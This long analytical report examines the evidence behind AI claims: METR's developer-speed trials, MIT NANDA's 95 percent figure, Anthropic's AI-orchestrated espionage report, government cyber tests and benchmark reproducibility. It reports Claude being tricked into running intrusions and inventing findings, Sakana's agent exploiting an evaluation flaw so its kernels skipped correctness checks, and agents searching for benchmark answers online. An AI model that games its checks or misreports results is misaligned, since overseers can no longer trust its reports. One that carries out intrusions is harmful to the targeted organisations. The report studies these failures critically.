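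Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to 70 of them and halves the time for the other 30, so it saves 15 percent of the total time. If the developer submits only the 70 tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no effect. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

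METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, which is plausible, but these data don't show how much larger.

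One participant in the first trial hinted at the problem, saying afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another because some tasks had to be done without AI. Becker and colleagues listed this kind of selection as a possible bias in 2025. If heavy AI users had already stayed away from the first trial, the 19 percent figure would overstate the slowdown for experienced developers as a group, though it would still be right for the 16 who took part.

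### What METR tried next

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a survey instead. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026) reports that 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. They also estimated how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they matter little. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but make little progress on the research by doing so.

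METR gives several reasons for caution about these numbers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The respondents also put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's trial had measured a slowdown at about that time, though it studied different people and measured time rather than value. Subtracting the trial's 40-point error to correct the new answers would be wrong, since nobody has shown that the error stayed the same as the tools improved.

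METR's November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, did not ask anyone to give up AI. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Since everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks best suited to AI. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps, and like the Copilot trial, it covers only one task.

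### How the 19 percent outlived its tools

In its July 2025 announcement, METR called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting" (quoted in the blog post *Study on AI Coding Tools*, 2025). Coverage soon left out the setting. The business magazine Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient, although the trial covered only open-source projects.

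The February 2026 update led to opposite headlines, even on the same blog. In March, *METR Admits It Underestimated AI's Productivity Impact* (2026) said that METR's estimates had been too low. Five weeks later, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026) said that developers were "still 19% slower" and that this finding hadn't changed. It also said that METR compared the AI users with "matched developers", but METR compared each developer's tasks with and without AI. Other posts announced that METR had now found an 18 percent boost, a claim that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected in April. The 18 percent is the estimate for 10 returning developers, and the posts left out both its interval and the 4 percent estimate for the 47 new developers.

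The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate. Many did refuse, but 57 took part, and their results point towards a speedup. In July 2026, a year after the original paper, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ran the old figure as news, under a headline that means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent". The headline is also slightly wrong, because someone who needs 19 percent more time does 1/1.19 as much per hour, a fall of 16 percent.

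The correction spread more slowly than the original result. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls the 2025 result being "all over the place" but describes coming across the February update only some time later.

Most of the trial's tasks dated from February and March 2025, so the Sina article described tools that were about 16 months old. In that time, programmers moved from editors that suggest changes to agents that carry out whole tasks. By February 2026, METR thought AI's effect on developers' speed was probably more favorable than its first trial had found. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

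## Two reported percentages and how they reached lawmakers

METR's 19 percent figure spread without the study's limits, even though METR had published them alongside it. Two other percentages from 2025 spread at least as far on much weaker evidence. In July, MIT's NANDA project reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and the press soon described investors as spooked. In November, Anthropic reported that an AI agent had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, and a congressional committee repeated the figure within two weeks. Readers need to know what each number is a percentage of before they can judge it.

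### The denominator behind the 95 percent

The first figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). According to Mind the Product's *Why most AI products fail*, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected survey responses from 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

The 95 percent figure excludes general chatbots and covers only task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job such as analysing contracts. Sixty percent of organisations had evaluated a task-specific tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had one in successful use. NANDA counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

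| Stage reached with task-specific tools | Share of organisations | Approximate number out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Never evaluated one | 40% | 21 |
| Evaluated one but ran no pilot | 40% | 21 |
| Ran a pilot without success | 15% | 8 |
| Succeeded | 5% | 2 or 3 |

Most of the 95 percent had therefore never run a pilot. Wiblin, of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, pointed out in 2026 that the success rate among organisations that had run one was 5/20, or 25 percent. For general chatbots, about 83 percent of pilots led to use.

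NANDA was inconsistent about what the 95 percent measured. In the executive summary, the 95 percent are organisations "getting zero return", but two sentences later the successful 5 percent are "integrated AI pilots". Further on, the 95 percent becomes a "failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". The data support only the narrower claim that 95 percent of organisations had no successful task-specific tool. Many of those could still have benefited from chatbots, which nearly 40 percent of organisations had deployed. Even a failed pilot may have brought some return. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in a post quoted by Raynovich (2025) in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that an effect too small to be "marked and sustained" is not the same as no effect.

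Raynovich also found it unclear whether the 5 percent referred to all organisations or only to those with pilots. If NANDA was counting the 52 organisations it interviewed, the 5 percent must refer to all of them, because the 20 percent with pilots would be about ten organisations, and 5 percent of ten is half an organisation. NANDA could have counted individual pilots instead, but it published no such count.

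The counting method from the Vercel case shows that no whole number of organisations out of 52 rounds to 5 percent or 20 percent. Two organisations, for example, is 4 percent and three is 6 percent. NANDA must have rounded to the nearest five percent or used a different sample. It calls the numbers "directionally accurate" and notes that sample sizes vary by category.

Two successes out of 52 give a 95 percent Wilson interval of 1 to 13 percent, and three give 2 to 16. The success rate among pilots is even less certain, since two successes in ten give an interval of 6 to 51 percent and three give 11 to 60. These intervals also assume a random sample, and Raynovich complains that NANDA disclosed very little about whom it interviewed.

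The observation period may also have been too short. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, quotes a limitation from the report's methodology, a "six-month observation period", but NANDA found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. A large company that began its pilot at the start of the six months would probably still have been working on it at the end, even if the pilot was going well.

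NANDA also reports that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time and tools built in-house about 33 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent figure. If these are success rates, the overall rate must lie between 33 and 67 percent, so it cannot be 5 or 25 percent. Elsewhere NANDA treats the same numbers as shares of all successful deployments. In that case, three deployments, two with partners and one in-house, would be enough to produce them.

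### What NANDA had to gain

NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI) develops protocols that let AI agents find one another and work together. Its report concludes that business tools fail because they don't remember or learn, that agents with memory would fix this, and that NANDA's own protocol is part of the infrastructure such agents need. According to Wiblin, all four authors worked on agents, one as a product manager at Microsoft and another as a startup founder, and the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

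Wiblin thinks the researchers are sincere and may well be right about agents. But they stand to benefit from both results they report, that current tools fail and that companies do better when they buy from outside. There were so few successful cases, and success was defined so loosely, that the researchers' judgement about borderline cases could have decided the result.

Their critics are not neutral either. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, runs a research service built on more than 130 published case studies of companies using AI, and Raynovich cites these as proof that the 95 percent figure is wrong. The case studies show that some companies report gains, but not what share of companies do, because the collection consists of successes, as Raynovich concedes.

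A milder version of NANDA's claim is quite plausible. McKinsey wrote in *The state of AI in 2026* that most organisations "have yet to see significant results" from their spending on AI. Wharton (2025) surveyed about 800 senior decision makers in the same summer as NANDA's report, and described where returns were emerging. It is a better source on returns than NANDA's report because it is much larger and repeats every year. But it too relies on what managers say about their own companies, and METR's trial showed how wrong people can be about their own gains.

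### From Fortune to the stock market

Most people learned of the figure from Fortune. Wiblin says that when Fortune's article went viral, the report was not publicly available, and the link led to a form for requesting a copy. Readers who did not wait for a copy had to rely on Fortune's account.

That account, by Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, has the headline "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". This turns a share of organisations into a share of pilots, a step that NANDA's executive summary had invited. Other changes were new:

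- Success became "rapid revenue acceleration", although NANDA had also counted gains in productivity.
- The sample grew from 52 interviews and 153 survey responses to 150 interviews and 350 employees.
- In-house tools succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones. NANDA's figures of 33 and 67 percent make it half as often.

The larger sample may have come from Estrada's interview with the report's lead author, Aditya Challapally, or from an earlier draft, but the article doesn't give a source for it.

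A day later, a second article in Fortune (2025) said that 95 percent of organisations reported "zero impact on profit and loss statements". Most of them had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no impact to report. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, then made a different claim, that 95 percent of pilots "do not hit their target performance", but NANDA had not compared any pilot with its targets.

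Raynovich quotes another Fortune headline, in which the report "spooked investors", and Wiblin writes that it contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq, the American stock index dominated by technology companies. The report may have contributed, but neither account separates its effect from that of other news affecting share prices at the time.

Wiblin also lists Forbes, Axios, Harvard Business Review and The Hill among the outlets that repeated the 95 percent figure. The Hill covers Congress and has many readers there, so the figure was available to lawmakers and their staff. This is a much weaker link to policy than the espionage figure has, because an official document relies on that figure.

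The corrections also contained errors. Penn scolded readers for misunderstanding the study, then repeated the denominator error by writing that custom AI projects emerged from the pilot stage only 5 percent of the time. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) credits Werbach with observing that the figure appears in one sentence without explanation, but the wording is Raynovich's, from the article that quoted Werbach. LeadDev also dates the report to September, weeks after the Fortune article was published.

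### How copies come to look like confirmation

Circular citation here means that many pages repeat one source and readers take them for independent support. Three trade press articles published between 19 and 28 August are an example: Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), Campus Technology's *MIT Report* (2025) and THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025). They open with nearly identical sentences and the same two quotations from the MIT report, so together they provide only one piece of evidence.

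A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a careful investigation is twice as likely to support the claim if it is true. Each independent investigation that supports it then doubles the odds. After five of them, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}=1\times 2^5=32,$$

which is a probability of 97 percent. If the other four merely copy the first, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 67 percent, however many more copies appear.

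Copied errors are strong evidence of a common source. Scholars of ancient texts use them to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake separately. Tom's Hardware repeats Fortune's inflated sample of 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, where the report gives 52 and 153. The Tom's Hardware numbers must therefore come from Fortune and not from the report. Tom's Hardware also names Fortune, but the mistake would identify the source even if it hadn't. An article that gives 52 and 153 has at least drawn on someone who opened the report.

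### What Anthropic counted

The second percentage comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that its investigators had confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers tricked the model by posing as security firms doing defensive tests. The AI searched for weaknesses, broke in and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

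According to the report, the AI carried out "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". Anthropic inferred this share from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not define a unit of tactical work or show the calculation.

The report contains two worked examples, one of a break-in and one of data theft, which list what the AI and the human operator each did and how long it took. A reader can use them to calculate the AI's share of the work in several ways.

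| What one counts | Break-in | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Listed steps | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Working time | 86 to 99% | 86 to 99% |
| Final approvals | 0% | 0% |

The ranges for working time are wide because Anthropic gave only ranges, such as one to four hours for the AI and two to ten minutes for the person. Counting steps gives results inside the published range, but this could easily be a coincidence, since the number of steps depends on how finely the work is divided. Counting requests to the model would probably put the AI's share above 99 percent. All of these are defensible measures of how much the AI did, but a headline of "99 percent" or "none of the decisions" would have given a very different impression of the same events.

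The report also gives the AI's 80 to 90 percent as a share of tactical work, but the humans' 10 to 20 percent as a share of "total effort". The two add up to 100 only if all the effort was tactical, but Anthropic describes the humans' role as strategic. If strategic work was a fifth of the total and people did all of it, an AI that did 85 percent of the tactical work would have done 68 percent of the whole (0.85 × 0.8).

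Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so the true human share of the work was probably larger than the visible one. The attackers also had to build the software that coordinated the agents, and to check Claude's results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Anthropic thinks they later handed some of their access to other teams. Some of the AI's work was also worthless, such as reporting login details that didn't work, but it counts as much toward a share of activity as a successful break-in does.

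### The evidence Anthropic released

Anthropic argued that the speed of the operation "proves" the AI was working autonomously, since at its peak it carried out several operations per second. No person types that fast, so this rules out someone entering each command by hand. But ordinary scripts run much faster, and the attackers relied mostly on standard security tools connected by their own software. We therefore can't tell from speed alone whether the model chose the steps or a programmer had fixed them in advance. Anthropic also argued that the model read far more data than it wrote, which suggested it was analysing the data itself instead of explaining it to a person. But a person asking for a short summary of a long file would produce the same pattern.

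Anthropic also gave no baseline for comparison. Hackers automated much of their routine work long before language models existed. If scripts would have done 60 percent of the same work in an ordinary campaign, the AI raised the automated share by 20 to 30 percentage points, to 80 or 90 percent. The increase would be 70 to 80 points if scripts would have done only 10 percent.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical, and Anthropic's 13-page report gives them reason to be. It contains no logs, no counts of requests for each stage and no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. It also omits technical indicators, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, which security teams could compare with their own records. Without any of these, an outsider can't check the percentage or even confirm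 that a particular break-in belonged to the campaign.

There can be good reasons to withhold such material, including the victims' privacy and a continuing investigation. Anthropic was also the only company that had these logs, and it published an account of its own product helping spies, which makes it hard to believe that it invented the campaign. But its interests were mixed, because the report also presents Claude as capable of the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" and urges security teams to adopt AI for defence. The evidence that the campaign happened is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the percentage, which is best read as an informed estimate by investigators who saw the data.

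### The committee's letters

Press accounts quickly simplified the figure. A day after the report came out, the security news site SecureWorld wrote that the attackers had automated "80–90% of the intrusion lifecycle". That lifecycle would include the strategic steps that people had handled themselves.

On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing on 17 December. In their letter, three Republican chairmen summarised the report over about a page. They kept more of it than most journalists did, including the word "approximately", the humans' role at decision points, and the model's habit of inventing results. But several things changed on the way:

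| Anthropic's report | The committee's letter |
|---|---|
| Inferred the share from tempo, request volumes and activity patterns | "Analysis and telemetry indicated" the share |
| "What we believe is the first documented case" | Anthropic "concluded" that it was the first documented case |
| Could see only the use of Claude | No mention of this limit |
| Described one campaign, from its own investigation | The incident "demonstrates" what state-sponsored attackers can now do |

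"Telemetry" means automatically recorded data, so the word makes the share sound like a measurement. The last change matters most because the committee stopped attributing the account to Anthropic and stated it as fact.

The letter has 12 footnotes. One cites a Wall Street Journal article published on the same day as Anthropic's report, and the other 11 cite the report itself. Ten of those consist only of "Id at 1", so a reader can't tell from them which page has the 80 to 90 percent figure. The committee's letter to another witness, Google Cloud, introduces the campaign in the same words, and its letter to Quantum Xchange, an encryption company that was also a witness, cites the same report in its first footnote.

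The press then reported on the letters. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) described the campaign as "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack", without indicating that this was Anthropic's belief. CyberScoop, which covers cybersecurity, changed "roughly 30" targets to "at least 30". By then a reader could find the campaign in company, press and congressional documents, and might reasonably have supposed that Congress had checked it, but all of these documents relied on Anthropic for the percentage.

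It was sensible for lawmakers to ask Anthropic to testify, because only the company could substantiate its claim, and lawmakers don't need proof before they ask questions. But in their letter they didn't ask how Anthropic had calculated the share, which would have been the most useful question.

### What later tests can confirm

The report claims that AI agents can carry out most of an attack without help, and independent tests can provide evidence about that. It also claims that an agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in this particular campaign, which only records of the campaign can settle.

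The first now has strong support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

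The 95 percent Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 on this one network runs from 76 to 100 percent. The conditions helped the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the test shows that agents can do this kind of work from beginning to end.

It shows less about the agents of September 2025, when Anthropic detected the campaign. According to AISI, no model completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, because the attackers had people to approve steps and correct mistakes, and they could try many targets. With a 10 percent chance of success at each of 30 organisations, they would have expected three break-ins, and the chance of at least one would have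 been

$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 0.96.$$

An agent that usually fails can therefore still produce a few real victims. But the calculation holds whether the AI did 50 or 90 percent of the work, so it doesn't help establish the AI's share.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that had reviewed the test network's design, quickly responded to AISI's result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The warning was based on a government test with a stated number of runs and a clear definition of success. The press still picked the most striking number. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline came from a single run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

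## Rules for reporting and repeating agent experiments

Anthropic released no logs from the espionage campaign, so outsiders could not check its 80 to 90 percent figure. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, made a bold claim of its own in February 2025, but it released enough material for others to test. Sakana had built an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU). It claimed that these ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a widely used software library. According to the electronics site Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders could not confirm the speedups, and Sakana soon admitted that its agent had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. (Import AI (2025), a newsletter, attributes those words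 to a Twitter user who had examined the kernels, but they come from Sakana's statement.)

Other tests of GPU programs have had similar faults. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that do nothing and still pass, because the checker reads the output from memory that the kernel never changed and that already holds a correct answer. Other kernels pass by calling an existing library instead of doing the computation themselves.

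A rare fault in the checker becomes serious when an agent makes many attempts and keeps the fastest. Suppose one incorrect kernel in 1,000 passes the checker. After 1,000 incorrect attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. That kernel will probably also rank first, because skipping work makes a kernel faster.

A reader can sometimes reject a claimed speedup without running anything. A GPU that moves 2,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory needs at least 2 milliseconds to move 4 gigabytes. If an operation has to move that much data and PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds, no correct kernel can be more than 1.5 times as fast. Much larger speedups are possible only where the standard version takes far longer than the minimum.

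Sakana's page now presents a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with a stricter benchmark. Its abstract reports kernels that outperform PyTorch "for practical applications" and no longer gives a speedup multiple. Sakana deserves some credit for publishing the material, without which outsiders could not have found the fault.

### Rerunning, reproducing and replicating

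The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes three ways of repeating an experiment. Repeatability means the same team gets the same result with the same setup. Reproducibility means a different team gets the same result using the original team's code and data. Replicability means a different team gets the same result with materials it developed independently. The ACM swapped its definitions of the last two terms in 2020 to match other sciences, so older computing papers may use them the other way round.

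A claim can be false even when a rerun or reproduction succeeds. Anyone who ran Sakana's kernels through Sakana's checker would have got the same false speedups, so the critics had to question the checker as well. A replication with a new checker would probably have avoided the fault, though two teams can make the same mistake. Yang and Shi's test of Google's 45 percent rule was a replication because they built their own team of agents and used a different benchmark.

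| What the authors release | To reproduce the number | To replicate the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The exact set, with starting files | A description good enough to collect similar ones |
| Prompts and harness | The full text and code | An account of the feature under test |
| Model | The dated version and its settings | The version, to judge whether a newer one is comparable |
| Transcripts | Every run, including failures | Helpful for explaining a different result |
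| Grader | The code, or the judge model and its prompt | The definition of success |
| Cost | Tokens, time and money per run | The budget each system had |

Transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, are especially useful because others can regrade them without paying for new runs. Researchers can also use them to find failures that a pass rate doesn't show. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a search for broken rules in transcripts from simulated customer service. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

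The ACM's definition of reproducibility includes the phrase "with stated precision", which is important for agents because their scores vary. Take a benchmark where identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, so an unchanged agent's scores will differ by more than

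$$1.96\times\sqrt2\times1.5\approx4.2$$

points about one time in twenty. An outsider who gets 57 percent where a company reported 60 has not shown that the company was wrong.

### When the model is no longer available

Most agents use models that run on a supplier's servers. The supplier can withdraw a model, or keep its name while changing the model itself, its safety filters or the serving software. Anthropic has since retired the Claude models that developers mostly used in METR's first trial, so nobody can repeat that trial exactly.

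If a later test with a newer model gives a different answer, the original result may have been wrong, or the model may have changed. A company can help distinguish between these explanations by running the old and new versions on the same tasks before the old one becomes unavailable. Researchers can also use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. They still need to record the serving software, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that small rounding differences could lead an agent to take different actions.

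Some evidence can still be checked after the model is no longer available. Outsiders could test Sakana's kernels without running the agent that wrote them, and they can also check a patch to a program or a saved transcript without running the agent that produced it.

### An agent that does nothing

Sakana's checker passed kernels that it should have failed, and many benchmarks for agents have faults of this kind. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find them. It has three parts:

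- **Task validity.** An agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is meant to test. An outdated website can make a task impossible for a capable agent, and a visible answer can make it trivial for a weak one.
- **Outcome validity.** The grader should report success if, and only if, the agent really completed the task.
- **Reporting.** The benchmark's authors should publish their data and code, describe known faults and report statistical uncertainty.

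Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten well-known benchmarks. In one of them, a customer-service test called τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38 percent). In those 19 tasks, the customer asks for something that the airline's policy forbids, and the grader checks mainly that the database has not changed. An agent that has crashed can therefore pass just as easily as one that understands the policy.

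These tasks are still worth having, because a real agent can fail them by granting a forbidden refund. But a combined score hides which kind of task an agent fails. An agent that passes 23 of the 50 tasks might have passed all 19 of these and only four of the other 31, in which case it can do almost no useful work. Or it might have passed five of these and 18 of the others, in which case it gives away refunds. Reporting the two groups separately would show the difference.

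The other benchmarks had different kinds of faults. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100 percent without solving anything, because the tests were not properly isolated from it. KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because it tested them on too narrow a range of inputs. On OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, scores were too low because websites had changed since the tasks were written. A faulty benchmark can therefore understate an agent's performance as well as overstate it.

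The checklist is meant for people who build benchmarks, and answering it fully requires access to the tasks and the grader. But any company can run its own test on an agent that does nothing, at almost no cost, and publish that score beside the real agent's score.

### Testing many agents under the same conditions

Companies usually test their agents in their own harnesses, which makes their scores hard to compare. Princeton researchers set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to run agents from different developers through shared software that also records what each run costs. Their 2025 paper reports 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. In most of their comparisons, giving a model more reasoning effort did not raise its accuracy. They also used a language model to search the transcripts and found agents looking for the benchmark online instead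 of solving the task.

Researchers from the same project then studied reliability, and Princeton University submitted the results to the US government in March 2026. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes giving the same result each time and coping with reworded instructions, improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They also recommended that the government adopt their own method of measuring reliability, though the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on that method.

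Testing every model under identical conditions is not always fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators always use the same grader for every model. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits a model poorly reveals little about what that model can do. A shared harness can put a model at a disadvantage in the same way. Rerunning the models in one harness therefore shows how they compare in that harness, and a company may fairly reply that its product does better in another.

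### What NIST recommends

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement standards, published a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. This voluntary guide covers language models and agents. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, record their settings, estimate uncertainty and limit their claims to what the test supports. It also suggests publishing results for each task and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

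Comments on the draft closed in March, and the international network was still citing the draft in July. NIST said in its announcement that it based the practices on its own research and its experience testing models with US companies. The announcement cites no company's results.

A second NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. In it, NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on similar questions. The difference affects how much repeated runs can help. Let n be the number of tasks and k the number of runs of each. Let τ² be the variance of the pass probability between tasks, and ω² the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard errors are then

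$$SE_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{nk}},\qquad SE_{\text{generalized}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\omega^2/k}{n}}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 30 tasks and a 15 percent chance of passing each of 20 others. Its average pass rate is 60 percent, ω² is 0.105 and τ² is 0.135.

| Runs of each task | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
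|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |

Five runs cut the first error by more than half but the second by only a fifth.

NIST estimates generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a-d.$$

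The NIST document recommends, but does not require, a method that treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. Analyzing many models' results together helps to estimate each question's difficulty, which can make the estimates of ability more precise. The method also relies on assumptions about how difficulty varies and on the questions being representative. NIST demonstrated it with its own tests of 22 models, so the figures do not come from companies. The tests used three sets of questions, none of which tests agents.

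NIST also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In slides from an April webinar, NIST (2026) lists work on international standards, on measuring agents and on how agents prove their identity and get permission to act. These are plans and research projects, so they don't yet specify what evidence a company needs to support a pass rate. In August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an optional four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests of AI systems, including agents.

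The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns studies like METR's. NIST published it on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February on how to measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI. (SI seems to stand for superintelligence.) The centre responsible has apparently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, which could affect who finishes the drafts.

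### Guidance and law elsewhere

In July 2026, the international network published what AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as its first guide. The network advises evaluators to calculate whether they have enough test items, consider whether models have already seen the questions, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. If evaluators adjust a prompt or a scoring guide after seeing results, they should record each change and its effect. These records would reveal some of the trials that otherwise go unreported and make a winning variant look better than it is.

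The guide is not binding and does not cover agents. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol, a Princeton preprint on reliability, and Zhu and colleagues' paper. Governments are therefore using grey literature here too, but for its methods, whereas the House committee's letter had repeated a company's percentage.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises companies to test repeatedly whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. This advice isn't based on any company's reported pass rate.

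Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that it barely explains what these are. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds some detail. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible, internally valid (the test is sound) and externally valid (its result holds outside the test).

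In the United States, the strongest duties apply to the government's own use of AI. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that federal agencies must test high-impact systems in realistic conditions before deployment and monitor them afterwards. A vendor's blog post alone would not meet that duty.

### Cost, trade secrets and leaked questions

The most common objection to these rules is cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's figures work out at about $1.84 per attempt at a task. At that price, detecting a two-point difference between two agents on a 500-task benchmark would cost about $17,000, with each agent running the full benchmark nine times. Detecting a one-point difference would take 36 runs each and cost about $66,000. An AI company can afford this, but an engineer writing up a weekend project usually can't.

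That engineer can still report the number of tasks and runs, with a wide interval, at no extra cost. If a team publishes its transcripts, others can check the grading without paying for new runs. The international network accepts that evaluators have to balance precision against their budget, and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

Companies also have secrets to protect, including customers' data, prompts and the design of their harness. Some go further and forbid testing. Ho and colleagues describe an AI startup whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product had the school not negotiated the clause away. Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify a ban that broad, and companies would put few secrets at risk by disclosing how many tasks there were, how many the agent passed and how often people disagreed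 with the grader.

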